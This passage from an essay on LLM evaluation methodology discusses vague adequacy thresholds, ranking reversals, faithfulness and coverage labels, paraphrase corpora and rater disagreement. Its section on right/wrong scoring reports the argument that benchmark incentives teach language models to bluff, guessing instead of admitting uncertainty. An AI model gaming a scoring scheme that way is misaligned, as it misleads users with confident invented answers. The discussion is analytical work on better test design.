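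Guidelines also probably work less well for open-ended text. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Their kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice to align their standards. Röttger and colleagues themselves accept that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement. For instance, guidelines could hardly cover every acceptable omission from every news item.

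A decision calls for one final label, but each rater doesn't have to choose just one. A newspaper could collect response sets, in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable, and print a summary only if 80% of raters include "adequate" in theirs. If it later found 80% too strict, it could apply a new rule to the same ratings. It couldn't do this as well with forced choices, because they don't record which raters had doubts.

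The number of verdicts the newspaper needs depends on what it wants to know. One verdict per summary is enough to estimate how often a random reader would accept a random summary, as long as the newspaper picks raters at random from its readership. The adequacy rate then reflects disagreement among readers. The newspaper needs several verdicts on each summary to decide which ones to print, and many more to measure opinion on a single text accurately. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and cite a study that recruited 641 people to judge the toxicity of 15 texts.

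## Where the line falls, and whether it stays there

If a newspaper prints a summary only when at least 80% of raters find it adequate, the 80% is a threshold on the raters' verdicts. Each rater also draws a line between adequate and inadequate summaries, and the oracle's definition assumes that this line is sharp and never moves.

### Losing one detail at a time

Suppose a council meeting deals with 40 small matters, such as a broken bench and a parking permit, and an adequate summary covers them all. An editor then cuts the item about the bench. Nobody would say that this one cut makes the summary inadequate, and the same goes for every later cut. But after 40 cuts only "The council met on Tuesday" remains, and the reader learns almost nothing from it.

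Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the traditional version takes a heap of sand apart grain by grain. If sₙ is the summary with n details left, the argument runs:

1. Φ(s₄₀) = 1.
2. For every n from 1 to 40, if Φ(sₙ) = 1, then Φ(sₙ₋₁) = 1.
3. Therefore Φ(s₀) = 1.

The conclusion is false and the full summary is clearly adequate, so not every cut can be harmless. At some point, losing a single detail must change Φ's verdict from 1 to 0, and a detail such as a broken bench could be the difference between a good summary and a bad one.

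Some philosophers accept this. Their view, *epistemicism*, is that the line is sharp but nobody can know where it is. The definition of Φ can then stay exactly as it is, but human ratings become less trustworthy near the line, because even a unanimous panel may put a text on the wrong side. Many people find it hard to believe that the ordinary meaning of "adequate" could fix a boundary so precisely.

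Others hold that borderline summaries have no verdict. Φ is then undefined for some outputs, contrary to premise 1 of the oracle's definition. In a popular version, *supervaluationism*, a summary is adequate only if it passes on every reasonable way of drawing a sharp line. If 70 summaries out of 100 pass on every reasonable line, 20 on some and 10 on none, then α is between 70% and 90%, and further ratings can't narrow the range. But the borderline region also needs an edge, and cutting the bench doesn't seem to turn a clearly adequate summary into a borderline one either.

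A third group treats adequacy as a matter of degree. Φ then returns any number from 0 to 1, and each cut might lower it by only 0.025, but 40 cuts would take it from 1 to 0. The adequacy rate becomes an average, and an average of 0.5 could mean that every summary is half adequate or that half are perfect and half are worthless. An editor who has to print or reject a summary still needs a threshold.

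For an evaluator, the choice between these views probably matters less than the number of outputs near the line. If nearly all of a system's summaries are clearly good or clearly bad, all three views give about the same α. An evaluator can also remove the vagueness by stipulating a line, such as requiring a summary to cover at least 25 of the 40 matters, but somebody has to choose that number.

### How the threshold can decide a ranking

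Say raters score summaries from 1 to 5. System A gets a 5 on half of its outputs and a 2 on the rest, while system B always gets a 4. Their adequacy rates depend on the lowest score that counts as adequate:

| Threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 50% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 50% | 100% |
| 5 only | 50% | 0% |

B wins by 50 points if a 4 is good enough and loses by 50 if it isn't. Collecting more ratings wouldn't settle which system is better, because with a hundred per system either result would be highly significant. The right threshold depends on how the text will be used. A newspaper that needs a printable summary of every item should choose B, provided a 4 is printable. An advertising agency that wants one brilliant slogan and can throw the rest away should choose A.

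Such a reversal isn't always possible. If, at every possible score, one system has at least as large a share of outputs at or above that score as the other, no threshold can rank it lower. An evaluator can check this quickly with graded scores but not with yes/no verdicts, because the raters have already applied a threshold in their heads and recorded only the result.

### Incomplete and overlong answers

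Many outputs are hard to place because they are partly right. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers to factual questions into eight classes. One of its examples is a request to name three cities in Europe. Three of the classes are for fully correct answers, which repeat the reference, paraphrase it or give three other European cities. An "overinclusive-valid" answer adds something true that nobody asked for, such as where the cities are. A "partial" answer names only two cities. An "overinclusive-invalid" answer gives what the question asked for but adds something false, such as a city outside Europe. The last two classes cover answers that are simply wrong and answers that contradict the reference or the question.

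Yotkova and colleagues had people classify the answers of three older models to about 1,000 exam-style questions. Between 26% and 37% of each model's answers fell into the three mixed classes. Adding up the counts from the top class downwards gives a different adequacy rate for each place where an evaluator might draw the line:

| Answers that count as adequate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
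|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct only | 61.5% | 41.8% | 58.7% |
| Also correct with true extras | 82.8% | 53.3% | 81.2% |
| Also incomplete | 86.5% | 78.4% | 88.5% |
| Also correct with false extras | 87.1% | 79.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-4o leads Gemini by almost 30 points if incomplete answers fail, but by only 8 if they pass. It is slightly ahead of Qwen on the stricter lines and slightly behind on the more lenient ones, though those gaps could be chance. Only one person classified each answer, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The prompt asked for short answers without elaboration, which may have produced more incomplete answers than usual.

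Ranking the classes also requires judgement. Yotkova and colleagues rank a correct answer with additional true information above an incomplete one, but accept that some applications may need the opposite order. A reader of news alerts, for example, might prefer an alert that omits a fact to one that adds background.

Their own automatic metric, CAP, usually ranks this pair in the wrong order. CAP turns the reference and the answer into statements and uses a language model to estimate whether each follows from the other, with 85% of the weight on whether the answer follows from the reference. "Paris and Rome" follows from "Paris, Rome and Madrid", so an incomplete answer scores well. A true remark about the climate of Madrid doesn't follow from the reference, so it lowers the score. CAP ranked the overinclusive answer above the incomplete one in only 16% of such pairs, although it ordered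 78% of all pairs correctly. A binary metric built from CAP would therefore tend to accept incomplete answers before it accepted long but accurate ones.

Eight classes describe an answer better than two, but they don't remove the sorites problem. As the council summary loses its details, it must pass from complete to partial at some point, and that point is as hard to find as the one where it becomes inadequate.

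### Why right/wrong scoring rewards guessing

"I don't know" is also hard to classify. It isn't a correct answer, but it does less damage than a confident mistake. Most tests of language models score both as zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this teaches models to bluff.

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

answer: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

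A guess is therefore better whenever p is above zero. A model with no information about people's birthdays will earn about one point for every 365 it guesses, and none if it answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which that answer might still score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

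The paper proposes a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions would state a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model does best by answering when it is more than t confident and otherwise abstaining. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper misprints the middle figure as 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.)

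The penalty can reverse a ranking. Two models might both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one model says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right.

| Scoring | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 76 |
| t = 0.5 | 70 | 52 |
| t = 0.75 | 70 | 4 |

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. The paper adds that the test should announce t. Otherwise a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and a low score may only mean that its developers guessed the wrong penalty.

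The arithmetic is sound and shows what the scoring rewards, but it doesn't show how much of the invention in real models comes from that scoring. The proposal also moves the arbitrary choice from the line between right and wrong to the value of t. The paper concedes that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. If one false statement makes a whole biography incorrect, a biography with one false statement gets the same penalty as a biography with ten.

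Summarisers face a similar incentive. A cautious one that can't identify why the pool is closing might leave the reason out. But if the raters reject summaries without a reason, that summary scores 0, so a guess like (a)'s "because repairs would cost $2 million" can't score lower and might score higher.

### Standards that change during grading

Even a carefully chosen line may shift as people apply it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software with language models grade a model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, organisations or other named things from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence describing each of them. The participants gave outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a program selected automatic checks that agreed with these grades.

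Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a thumbs down to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades.

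People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Some of this is compatible with a fixed oracle. If raters notice an invented fact in the tenth output and realise that such inventions should always fail, they have discovered the standard they already held and can correct the first nine grades. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is more troubling, because the participants seem to have adjusted the standard to what the model could do. With a better model, they might have kept the strict rule.

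A rater who relaxes the rule partway through grading can give different scores to two equally good systems. Suppose 60% of each system's outputs contain only proper nouns and another 30% contain mostly proper nouns. The rater grades 100 outputs from system A, accepting only the first kind for the first 50 and both kinds after that. System A passes 30 times in the first half and 45 times in the second, or 75% in total. The rater then grades system B by the relaxed rule, and it passes 90% of the time. Mixing the two systems' outputs in random order would remove most of this false 15-point lead. Regrading the early outputs would remove all of it, provided the rater's standard had settled by then.

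It is unclear whether standards settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants' criteria depended on the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which never finish interpreting the law. But their participants had at most 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool, so the study can't show whether standards would settle after a week of grading.

Later studies support the basic observation. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals to write criteria for a model's advice. They wrote the criteria after reading the request and could revise them after reading three answers. Both the experts and the others added criteria at the second stage. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb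 cycling after an answer recommended them, but seems to have held that requirement all along. Another saw an answer that began with a clear verdict on a food and then added a requirement for one, which seems to have come from the answer itself.

Everyone in that study saw the answers before revising, so some additions may have come simply from having more time to think. They also wrote criteria without giving verdicts, so the study doesn't show how many verdicts would have changed. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 practitioners also discovered their criteria piecemeal while looking at scored texts, but three of the researchers had worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

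Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could have been chance. Individual scores changed much more. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score both times. A particular researcher's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points to be good evidence that their opinion had shifted. The researchers gave about the same importance to originality, feasibility and other qualities both times.

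Despite the paper's title, this looks more like noise in individual scores than a drifting standard. The noise would still affect yes/no verdicts. If the scores followed a bell curve and the threshold were in the middle, a reliability of 0.59 would mean that about 30% of the researchers reversed their verdict on an unchanged idea.

### A professional's work as the line

Evaluators can try to keep the line fixed by tying it to something other than the raters' own opinions. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the work of paid freelancers. They collected 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses, each with the brief, the input files and the finished work. Half of the projects had each taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

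An AI agent, meaning a program that works through a task on its own, gets the same brief and files. Raters then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. It falls short, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It fulfils the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It does that and is also better overall.

A project passes if at least two of its three raters give it the second or third verdict. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*, which is an adequacy rate with an explicit line.

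In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model. The same page lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

More lenient raters could hardly explain a rise of this size, because most of the early failures fell far below the standard for adequate work. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or empty files. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

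The professional's work gives raters the same point of comparison for every agent and in every year, so they have less room to lower their standards when all the agents are weak. The comparison also makes the percentage meaningful to anyone who hires freelancers.

The raters still have to imagine the reasonable client. They must also combine two tests that can give different results, since a client might happily accept a logo that is a little worse than an excellent professional one. No verdict covers that case. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they went back to an overall judgement, which took raters 11 minutes on average.

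Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared line, since two raters who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. They also checked every deliverable that had passed, which protects against undeserved passes but not against undeserved failures. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. At an automation rate of 41%, far more of the work is probably close to the professional's level, so the position of the line should affect the result more than it did in 2025.

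A strict line also reveals little about systems well below it. The six agents of 2025 each succeeded on between 2 and 6 projects, so a single project could change their order. ChatGPT agent ranked fifth by automation rate but third when raters compared the agents' work directly.

A newspaper could adopt the same kind of standard and ask whether an automatic summary is at least as good as the one its own reporter wrote. For the pool item, the raters would then have a definite text to compare with (b). If the reporter's version also mentioned the cost and the free entry, the raters would still have to decide whether (b) was as good without those details.

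## Summaries and paraphrases: several requirements in one verdict

A good summary is true to its source, reports what matters, makes sense on its own and is short. A good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its wording. The oracle's definition assumes that a single yes or no can cover all such requirements. The verdict is easy when a text meets every requirement, but many texts meet some and fail others.

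### Four requirements for a summary

The requirements for a summary are *faithfulness* (everything in it agrees with the source), *coverage* (it includes what matters), *coherence* and *brevity*. The five summaries of the council news do very differently on them:

| Candidate | Faithful | Covers what matters | Coherent | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "The pool will close because repairs would cost $2 million." | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
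| (b) "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (c) "Residents get free entry to Park Road until 2028." | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| (d) "The council voted to keep the pool." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (e) Word-for-word copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Candidate (c) fails on coverage and (e) fails on brevity. An editor could repair (e) by deleting a sentence or two, but would have to go back to the news item to repair (c). Candidate (c) also leaves out the word "pool", so a reader who doesn't know the town may not understand why there is a charge to enter Park Road.

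The requirements aren't independent. Candidate (d) fails on coverage as well as faithfulness, because its readers don't learn that the pool is closing. Coverage and brevity conflict, since adding the cost to (b) would make it more complete but longer.

### Inferred causes

Faithfulness seems the requirement best suited to a yes/no verdict. A rater can compare the summary with the source one claim at a time, and a single false claim is enough to fail the summary. Anyone who checks (d) against the news item, for example, will reject it.

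The difficulty is with claims that the source neither states nor rules out. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares two rules for such cases. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the output, and read R ⊨ c as "if R is true, c must be true". The rules are:

strict: reject the output if R ⊭ c for some claim c

lenient: reject it if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim that is untrue

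The news item doesn't entail that cost was the reason for the closure, so (a) fails under the strict rule. The item doesn't contradict that claim either, so (a) passes under the lenient rule unless somebody discovers that the council had a different reason. Both rules always return a yes or a no, but they give different verdicts on (a).

Other researchers take the strict side. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unsupported causal relationships among the typical errors of summarisers. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an automatic judge to reject any sentence with an unsupported inference. Under the same prompt, the judge must label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which produces a verdict on (a) without resolving the doubt.

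The opposing argument is that people routinely leave things unsaid and expect others to fill them in. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had two linguists check summaries of everyday conversations by two language models, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. In one conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary describes Johnny as "their son", though nobody in the conversation says so. Ferracane and colleagues call this a *circumstantial inference*. Such inferences made up about 38% of the two models' errors, compared with 1% for BART, an older summariser.

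They doubt that all of these are errors. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers don't spell out what their listeners already know, and parents don't remind each other whose son Johnny is. The same could apply to (a), if the reporter put the cost right after the vote so that readers would connect the two. But some plausible inferences are weaker than others. In another conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter, though "honey" would fit a partner just as well.

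The consequences of a mistake matter too. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more serious than guessing at a family relationship. An inference that is acceptable in a summary of a chat might therefore be unacceptable in a medical record, even with the same chance of being right, so judging even faithfulness requires a threshold for how likely an inference must be.

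### Labels between faithful and unfaithful

Some evaluators use more than two labels. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models and kept passages where automatic detectors often disagreed about whether a summary contained a hallucination. Eleven people, most of them experts on the subject, then marked the doubtful passages. They labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if it was clearly wrong or baseless, "benign" if common sense or general knowledge supported it and a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if the answer might depend on who was asked.

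Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries. It was 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third class. These figures probably overstate the raters' agreement, because the raters had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement could be as low as 0.

The treatment of the in-between labels had a large effect on the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that count as failures for three of the models:

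| What counts as a failure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucinations only | 39% | 49% | 64% |
| Also questionable ones | 52% | 62% | 74% |
| Also benign ones | 66% | 84% | 79% |

Claude's pass rate is 15 points higher than Phi's under the most lenient threshold and 5 points lower under the strictest. With only about 60 summaries per model, those gaps may be partly chance. But a third of Claude's summaries pass or fail depending only on how the two in-between labels are counted. The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose hard cases.

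Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise "benign" and "questionable" as too vague and offer logical definitions instead. For a sentence s in the summary, a document D and outside knowledge E, the main classes are:

- Supported: D ⊨ s
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s
- Out-Dependent: D ⊭ s, but D and E together entail s
- Fabricated: D entails neither s nor its negation, and D and E together don't entail s

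A sentence is Ambiguous if it has several readings that lead to different classes. In an example of an Out-Dependent sentence, the document mentions the sixth time the golfer Jack Nicklaus earned a green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows these are the same thing, but other readers would have to look it up.

Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They labelled 74% supported, 15% contradicting or fabricated, 9% Out-Dependent and under 1% Ambiguous. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were clearly unfaithful, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. The summaries in the collection average five sentences. If these doubtful sentences occurred at random, 58% of GPT-5's five-sentence summaries would contain at least one, and the verdict on those summaries could depend on how the evaluator treats it.

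The definitions are precise, but it still isn't obvious which label fits (a). Ding and colleagues count knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, so a rater who thinks the reporter's choice of order communicates a reason could call (a) supported. One who disagrees, but finds council minutes that give the cost as the reason, should label it Out-Dependent. If their search turns up nothing, the label is Fabricated. The Ambiguous label is for sentences with several readings, but a rater who finds one reading obvious may never notice the others.

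*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) suggests removing ambiguous summaries first and judging only the rest. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but it also rewards vagueness, because systems are not judged on their unclear summaries. If an evaluator similarly dropped all of GPT-5's doubtful sentences, about 7% of the remainder would be unfaithful, whereas counting the doubtful sentences as failures would give 22%.

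### What people consider important

Coverage is harder to judge than faithfulness because the source doesn't determine which of its facts belong in a summary. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, started from the idea that no single best summary exists. Their *Pyramid method* measures a fact's importance by how many people include it in their summaries.

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe the procedure in detail. Several people summarise the same source. Annotators split these summaries into *content units*, each expressing one piece of information, and give each unit a weight equal to the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is

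total weight of its units / largest total possible with the same number of units

Suppose four reporters summarise the council news. All four mention the closure, three the cost, two the free entry and one the vote count, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Candidate (b) mentions the closure and the vote count, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Candidate (c) mentions only the free entry and scores 2/4. Candidate (a) has the two heaviest units and scores 7/7, and the copy (e) scores 10/10. The score doesn't reflect the useless length of (e), or the disputed "because" in (a) unless the annotators treat it as a separate unit. Nenkova and colleagues intended the method to measure only the choice of content, and the language to be evaluated separately.

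They also tested how much a summary's score depends on whose summary serves as the reference, using ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles. With a single reference, the score of one summary ranged from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, and comparing two summaries led to a different conclusion than with nine references 35% of the time. With five references, this fell to 10%, and a clearly better summary never came out worse. One person's summary is therefore a poor standard for coverage, even if that person writes well.

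Pairs of annotators searched automatic summaries for content units from a known list and reached moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.49 and 0.68. They had no training and worked under time pressure. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) later simplified the method so that people recruited online could use it.

*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) made the units smaller and more uniform by turning each reference summary into question-answer pairs, 17 on average. "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote" would become "What will close? The pool" and "After what will it close? A 6–3 vote". Raters then decide whether a new summary contains each answer. Agreement between raters (alpha) averaged 0.74, similar to the 0.75, 0.73 and 0.66 in three earlier content-unit studies.

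These figures measure agreement on whether a detail is present, not whether it should be. QAPyramid uses one reference summary per article and gives equal weight to every detail in that summary, so whoever wrote it decided which details matter before the raters began.

A copy of the whole source would get a perfect score here too, so the method includes a length penalty. If a summary without repetition is L times as long as the reference, and L is above 1, its score is multiplied by

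e^((1 − L)/6)

The reference here is (b), which has 8 words. The copy (e) contains both details but has 31 words, so its score falls from 1 to 0.62. Candidate (a) has 10 words and contains one of the two details, so it gets 0.48, still less than the copy. The researchers chose the constant 6 to remove the correlation between score and length in their data, which were news summaries much longer than (b). Nobody established that readers would trade coverage for brevity at this rate.

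Experts also disagree when asked directly what matters. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 18 experts rate how important it is for a summary to answer particular questions. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for the related-work sections of papers on language technology and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Two astrophysicists gave the lowest rating to a question about a study's broader context, because fellow experts would already know the context. A third rated the same question 4 out of 5.

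The experts rated questions for a whole type of document, so some may have had different papers in mind. But they gave reasons for these ratings, and the ratings don't look like slips. Evaluators have to choose between such views to set an oracle for coverage, and those who ask only one expert may not notice that other views exist.

### Same meaning, different words

A paraphrase has only two requirements, to keep the meaning and to change the wording, but they conflict more sharply than the requirements for a summary. A word-for-word copy keeps the meaning but is useless as a paraphrase. Changing more of the wording makes the paraphrase more useful but also more likely to change the meaning.

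The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus contains 5,801 sentence pairs from online news, each with a yes/no label. Dolan and Brockett (2005) describe how they selected and labelled the pairs in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*. They first filtered for different wording, keeping only pairs that differed by at least eight word insertions or deletions. A program then picked out likely paraphrases. Two raters judged whether the sentences in each pair were "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The raters accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent.

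Two sentences are strictly equivalent if each entails the other, but the raters used a looser standard. Dolan and Brockett found that the strict one would leave them with pairs worded almost identically, such as two reports of the euro's rise that differed mainly in "price" and "level". They relaxed it to get more varied wording. For example, a sentence about "Researchers" decoding the genome of a "blight-causing culprit" could match one that credited a particular institute in California.

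The two raters agreed on 84% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.62. Dolan and Brockett were surprised that agreement was so high, given how loosely they had defined the task. Most attempts to make the task more concrete lowered agreement. When raters could tick a box to record that one sentence entailed the other, they became slower and more frustrated and agreed less often. Röttger and colleagues found the reverse for hate speech, where detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. One explanation is that sentence pairs differ in too many ways for general rules to help. A few narrow rules did help, such as treating a pronoun and the name it stands for as equivalent.

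The labels can also miss factual differences, because Dolan and Brockett replaced days, sums of money and some other details with generic tags before showing the sentences to raters. They restored the originals in the published corpus. If one sentence put a repair bill at $2 million and the other at $3 million, the amounts would have looked the same to the raters. A program that correctly rejects such a pair could therefore be marked wrong.

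In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) define *quasi-paraphrases* as sentences that convey roughly the same meaning in different words, and list 25 kinds of change that can produce them. To test the list, they made or collected ten sentence pairs for each kind of change and asked two people whether the pairs were paraphrases. The raters accepted 95% of synonym substitutions and 85% of changes between active and passive, but only 30% of swaps between a device and its operator, as in "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off". Agreement between the raters, measured by kappa, was 0.66. Each percentage is based on only 20 verdicts, so small differences mean little.

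Some of the changes depend on outside knowledge, such as replacing "the government" with "Bush" in a sentence about the Iraq war. These made up 32% of the changes in a sample from the Microsoft corpus, but only 6% in a sample of alternative translations. Two datasets of "paraphrases" can therefore test rather different abilities. The dependence on outside knowledge is the same problem as with the green jacket.

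### Paraphrase in one direction

If a paraphrase must have exactly the same meaning, the relation is symmetric: whenever A is a paraphrase of B, B is a paraphrase of A. With approximate sameness, the order can matter. Consider

A: "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote."

B: "The pool will close."

A entails B, but B doesn't entail A. Rewriting A as B drops a detail, which may be fine, but rewriting B as A adds a vote that B doesn't mention. An oracle for rewriting could therefore reasonably have Φ(A, B) = 1 and Φ(B, A) = 0. Its definition allows this because it treats the input and the output differently.

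Datasets often don't show which sentence can be inferred from the other. One of Bhagat and Hovy's examples links "Pat is flying in this weekend" and "Pat is flying in this Saturday" with a two-way arrow, though inferring "Saturday" from "weekend" is a guess. Dolan and Brockett's raters accepted a pair in which only one sentence described a company's new head as his predecessor's "longtime confidant". That label makes sense for recognising two reports of the same event, but using it to test a rewriting system means accepting an addition that the system could not have got from its input.

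The Turku Paraphrase Corpus, a Finnish collection, lets raters add an arrow showing which sentence in a pair is more general, or a mark for a difference in style. These supplement a four-point scale, which *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) describes. A pair gets a 4 if either sentence could replace the other in any context, a 3 if they mean the same only in the present context, and a 2 if they are related but not paraphrases. Annotators have applied the scheme to over 100,000 pairs, according to *Annotation guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021).

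A yes/no verdict would hide differences that the grades record. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (2021) reports the labels for a part of the corpus drawn from film subtitles, where 14,986 pairs are paraphrases in any context, 24,757 are paraphrases only in the given context, and 263 are merely related. The share of paraphrases is 37% if only the first group counts and 99% if the first two do. The second figure is so high partly because annotators had selected promising pairs, again with instructions to skip trivial rewordings.

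A finer rating scale doesn't remove disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 would suggest a weak paraphrase, though none of the four judged it to be one.

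Other recent datasets record the type of change. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), annotators first checked whether a model had correctly made a requested type of change to a sentence. Five of them then ranked the successful paraphrases from best to worst. The annotators in *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) likewise marked incorrect paraphrases as "wrong" and ranked the rest. Both procedures keep a yes/no verdict for correctness but also record that some correct paraphrases are better than others.

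### Requiring everything at once

A defender of the oracle can accept all these distinctions and define Φ as the conjunction of the requirements:

Φ(i, o) = faithful(i, o) · covers(i, o) · coherent(i, o) · brief(i, o)

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only if the summary meets every requirement. A paraphrase needs just two factors, one for meaning and one for wording, and a word-for-word copy correctly fails on wording. The definition is consistent, and it suits an editor who prints only faultless summaries. It also seems right for gross unfaithfulness, since brevity can't make up for the false claim in (d).

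One drawback of combining requirements in a single verdict is that a 0 does not identify which requirements failed. Four yes/no requirements allow 16 combinations, and 15 of them produce the same 0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) avoids this by having people judge the meaning and the naturalness of a paraphrase separately. Its worked examples paraphrase a sentence about a committee that approved a budget. A fluent version in which the committee rejects the budget fails on meaning, while "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget" fails only on naturalness. A combined verdict would give both a 0, although the first could mislead a reader and the second would only annoy one.

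The same loss affects the adequacy rate, α. Two summarisers might each have an α of 80%, one because a fifth of its summaries contain false claims and the other because a fifth are too long. An editor can usually see at a glance that a summary is too long, but has to check every summary from the first system against its source. If developers remove the false claims from summaries that are also too long, α doesn't change even though the summaries have improved.

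Separate pass rates don't determine α either. Suppose a system passes each of the four requirements 95% of the time. Then α is 80% if no summary fails more than one requirement, and 95% if the failures all fall on the same summaries.

Under the conjunction, strength in one requirement also never compensates for weakness in another. A rule that accepted any summary meeting three of the four requirements would pass both (c) and (e). Raters who give only an overall verdict may be using either rule, or something in between, and nobody can tell which from their verdicts. Even with a strict conjunction, somebody has to set the threshold for each requirement. Dolan and Brockett explained in their paper that they had relaxed sameness of meaning to get more varied wording, but a user who sees only the labels would have no way of knowing.

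With several raters, the conjunction can even give two answers. Suppose three people judge (a), and all find it coherent and brief. They disagree about the other two requirements:

| | Faithful | Covers what matters | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | No | Yes | Reject |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Reject |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Most raters think that (a) is faithful, and most think that it covers what matters, yet most reject it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. An evaluator who takes a majority on each requirement and then combines the results will accept (a), while one who takes a majority of the overall verdicts will reject it. Both correctly apply the rule that a text must meet every requirement. If the raters had answered a rubric with a separate question for each requirement, the evaluator could at least see the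 conflict.

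## Dialogue: a verdict that depends on the person and the rest of the conversation

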